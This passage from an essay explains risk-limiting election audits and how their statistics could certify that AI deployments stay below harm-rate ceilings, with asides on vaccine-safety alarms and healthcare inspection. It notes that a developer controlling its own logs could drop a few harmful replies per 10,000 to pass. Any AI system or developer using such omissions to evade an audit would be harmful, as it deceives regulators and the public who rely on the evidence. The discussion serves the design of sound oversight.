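If Alice really has 54% of the votes, an audit with a well-chosen stake confirms her win after about 940 ballots on average, even in an election with millions of voters. If she has 50.5%, it takes about 60,000. Officials can stop sampling at any time and count every ballot instead without increasing the risk of confirming a wrong result.

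Philip Stark's ALPHA test uses the reported result to set the bets. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) explains that the auditor uses the reported tally and the ballots seen so far to guess the average of the remaining ballots. An accurate guess reduces the number of ballots the auditor must check, and a wrong one doesn't raise the risk limit. In contests with several candidates, the auditor tests each reported winner against each reported loser. Every test must reach 1/α, but running several tests doesn't require a stricter threshold, because if the reported result is wrong, at least one reported winner did not beat some reported loser, and the test for that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing.

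The same reasoning would help a developer show that all ten of its deployments meet their ceilings. If the joint certificate requires every supporting bet to reach 20, the probability of wrongly granting it is at most 5%, and the developer does not need to divide that 5% allowance among the deployments.

AI deployment data can meet one condition of these audits fairly easily, because the replies from a past month are a fixed collection, like a pile of ballots, and an auditor with access can draw from them at random. The fallback, a complete count, is much harder to copy. A service that sends a million replies a day produces about 30 million in a month, too many for a team of people to read whenever a sample is inconclusive. A complete count also would not establish the next month's rate with certainty, whereas an election audit only has to check votes already cast.

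### Missing records matter more when harm is rare

Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume a trustworthy paper record of the votes, which lets an election audit catch faults in the software that counted them. A chatbot's logs come from the developer's own systems, so an error or omission in those systems affects both the claim and the evidence used to test it.

*Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) analyses a situation closer to this one, in which an adversary inspects the ballots, divides them into batches, controls their labels and may leave some unlabelled. The auditor allocates part of the risk limit to checking the list of ballots and part to looking for duplicates, and the audit is inconclusive if either check fails. For example, if each check takes 1% of a 5% risk limit, 3% remains for the vote, and the threshold rises from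 20 to 33. The auditor also treats the winning margin as smaller than reported, to allow for errors the checks might miss.

Such an allowance works in an election because margins are usually large compared with the errors. Leaving out 1% of the ballots cannot make an eight-point defeat look like a win. The same allowance would be useless for a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If the invented developer removed 2 harmful replies per 10,000 from its list, its apparent rate would fall from 3 to 1 in 10,000 and meet the ceiling. An auditor would have to meet a far stricter standard than any election needs, showing that the list is complete to within a few replies in 100,000.

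### Who has to act

The rules of an election audit set the response to weak evidence before anyone draws a ballot, while vaccine monitoring leaves more room for judgement. The Datalink's researchers investigated each alarm internally and reported only one of the ten to outside bodies, which kept nine false alarms from becoming public accusations.

Even after an alarm was confirmed, people disagreed about what to do. In September 2025 the advisory committee, by then chaired by Kulldorff, voted against giving MMRV to children under four. According to The Hill's *CDC panel votes to push back MMRV vaccine recommendation*, the main argument appeared to be the slightly higher risk of febrile seizures, which the Datalink had detected 18 years earlier. ABC News (2026) reported that a federal judge stayed the committee's votes in March 2026.

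An alarm about a hospital or doctor can reasonably lead to a closer look instead of a penalty. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a shift in English healthcare regulation towards using risk to decide where to inspect. An alarm could similarly entitle an AI regulator to a fresh random sample and independent graders.
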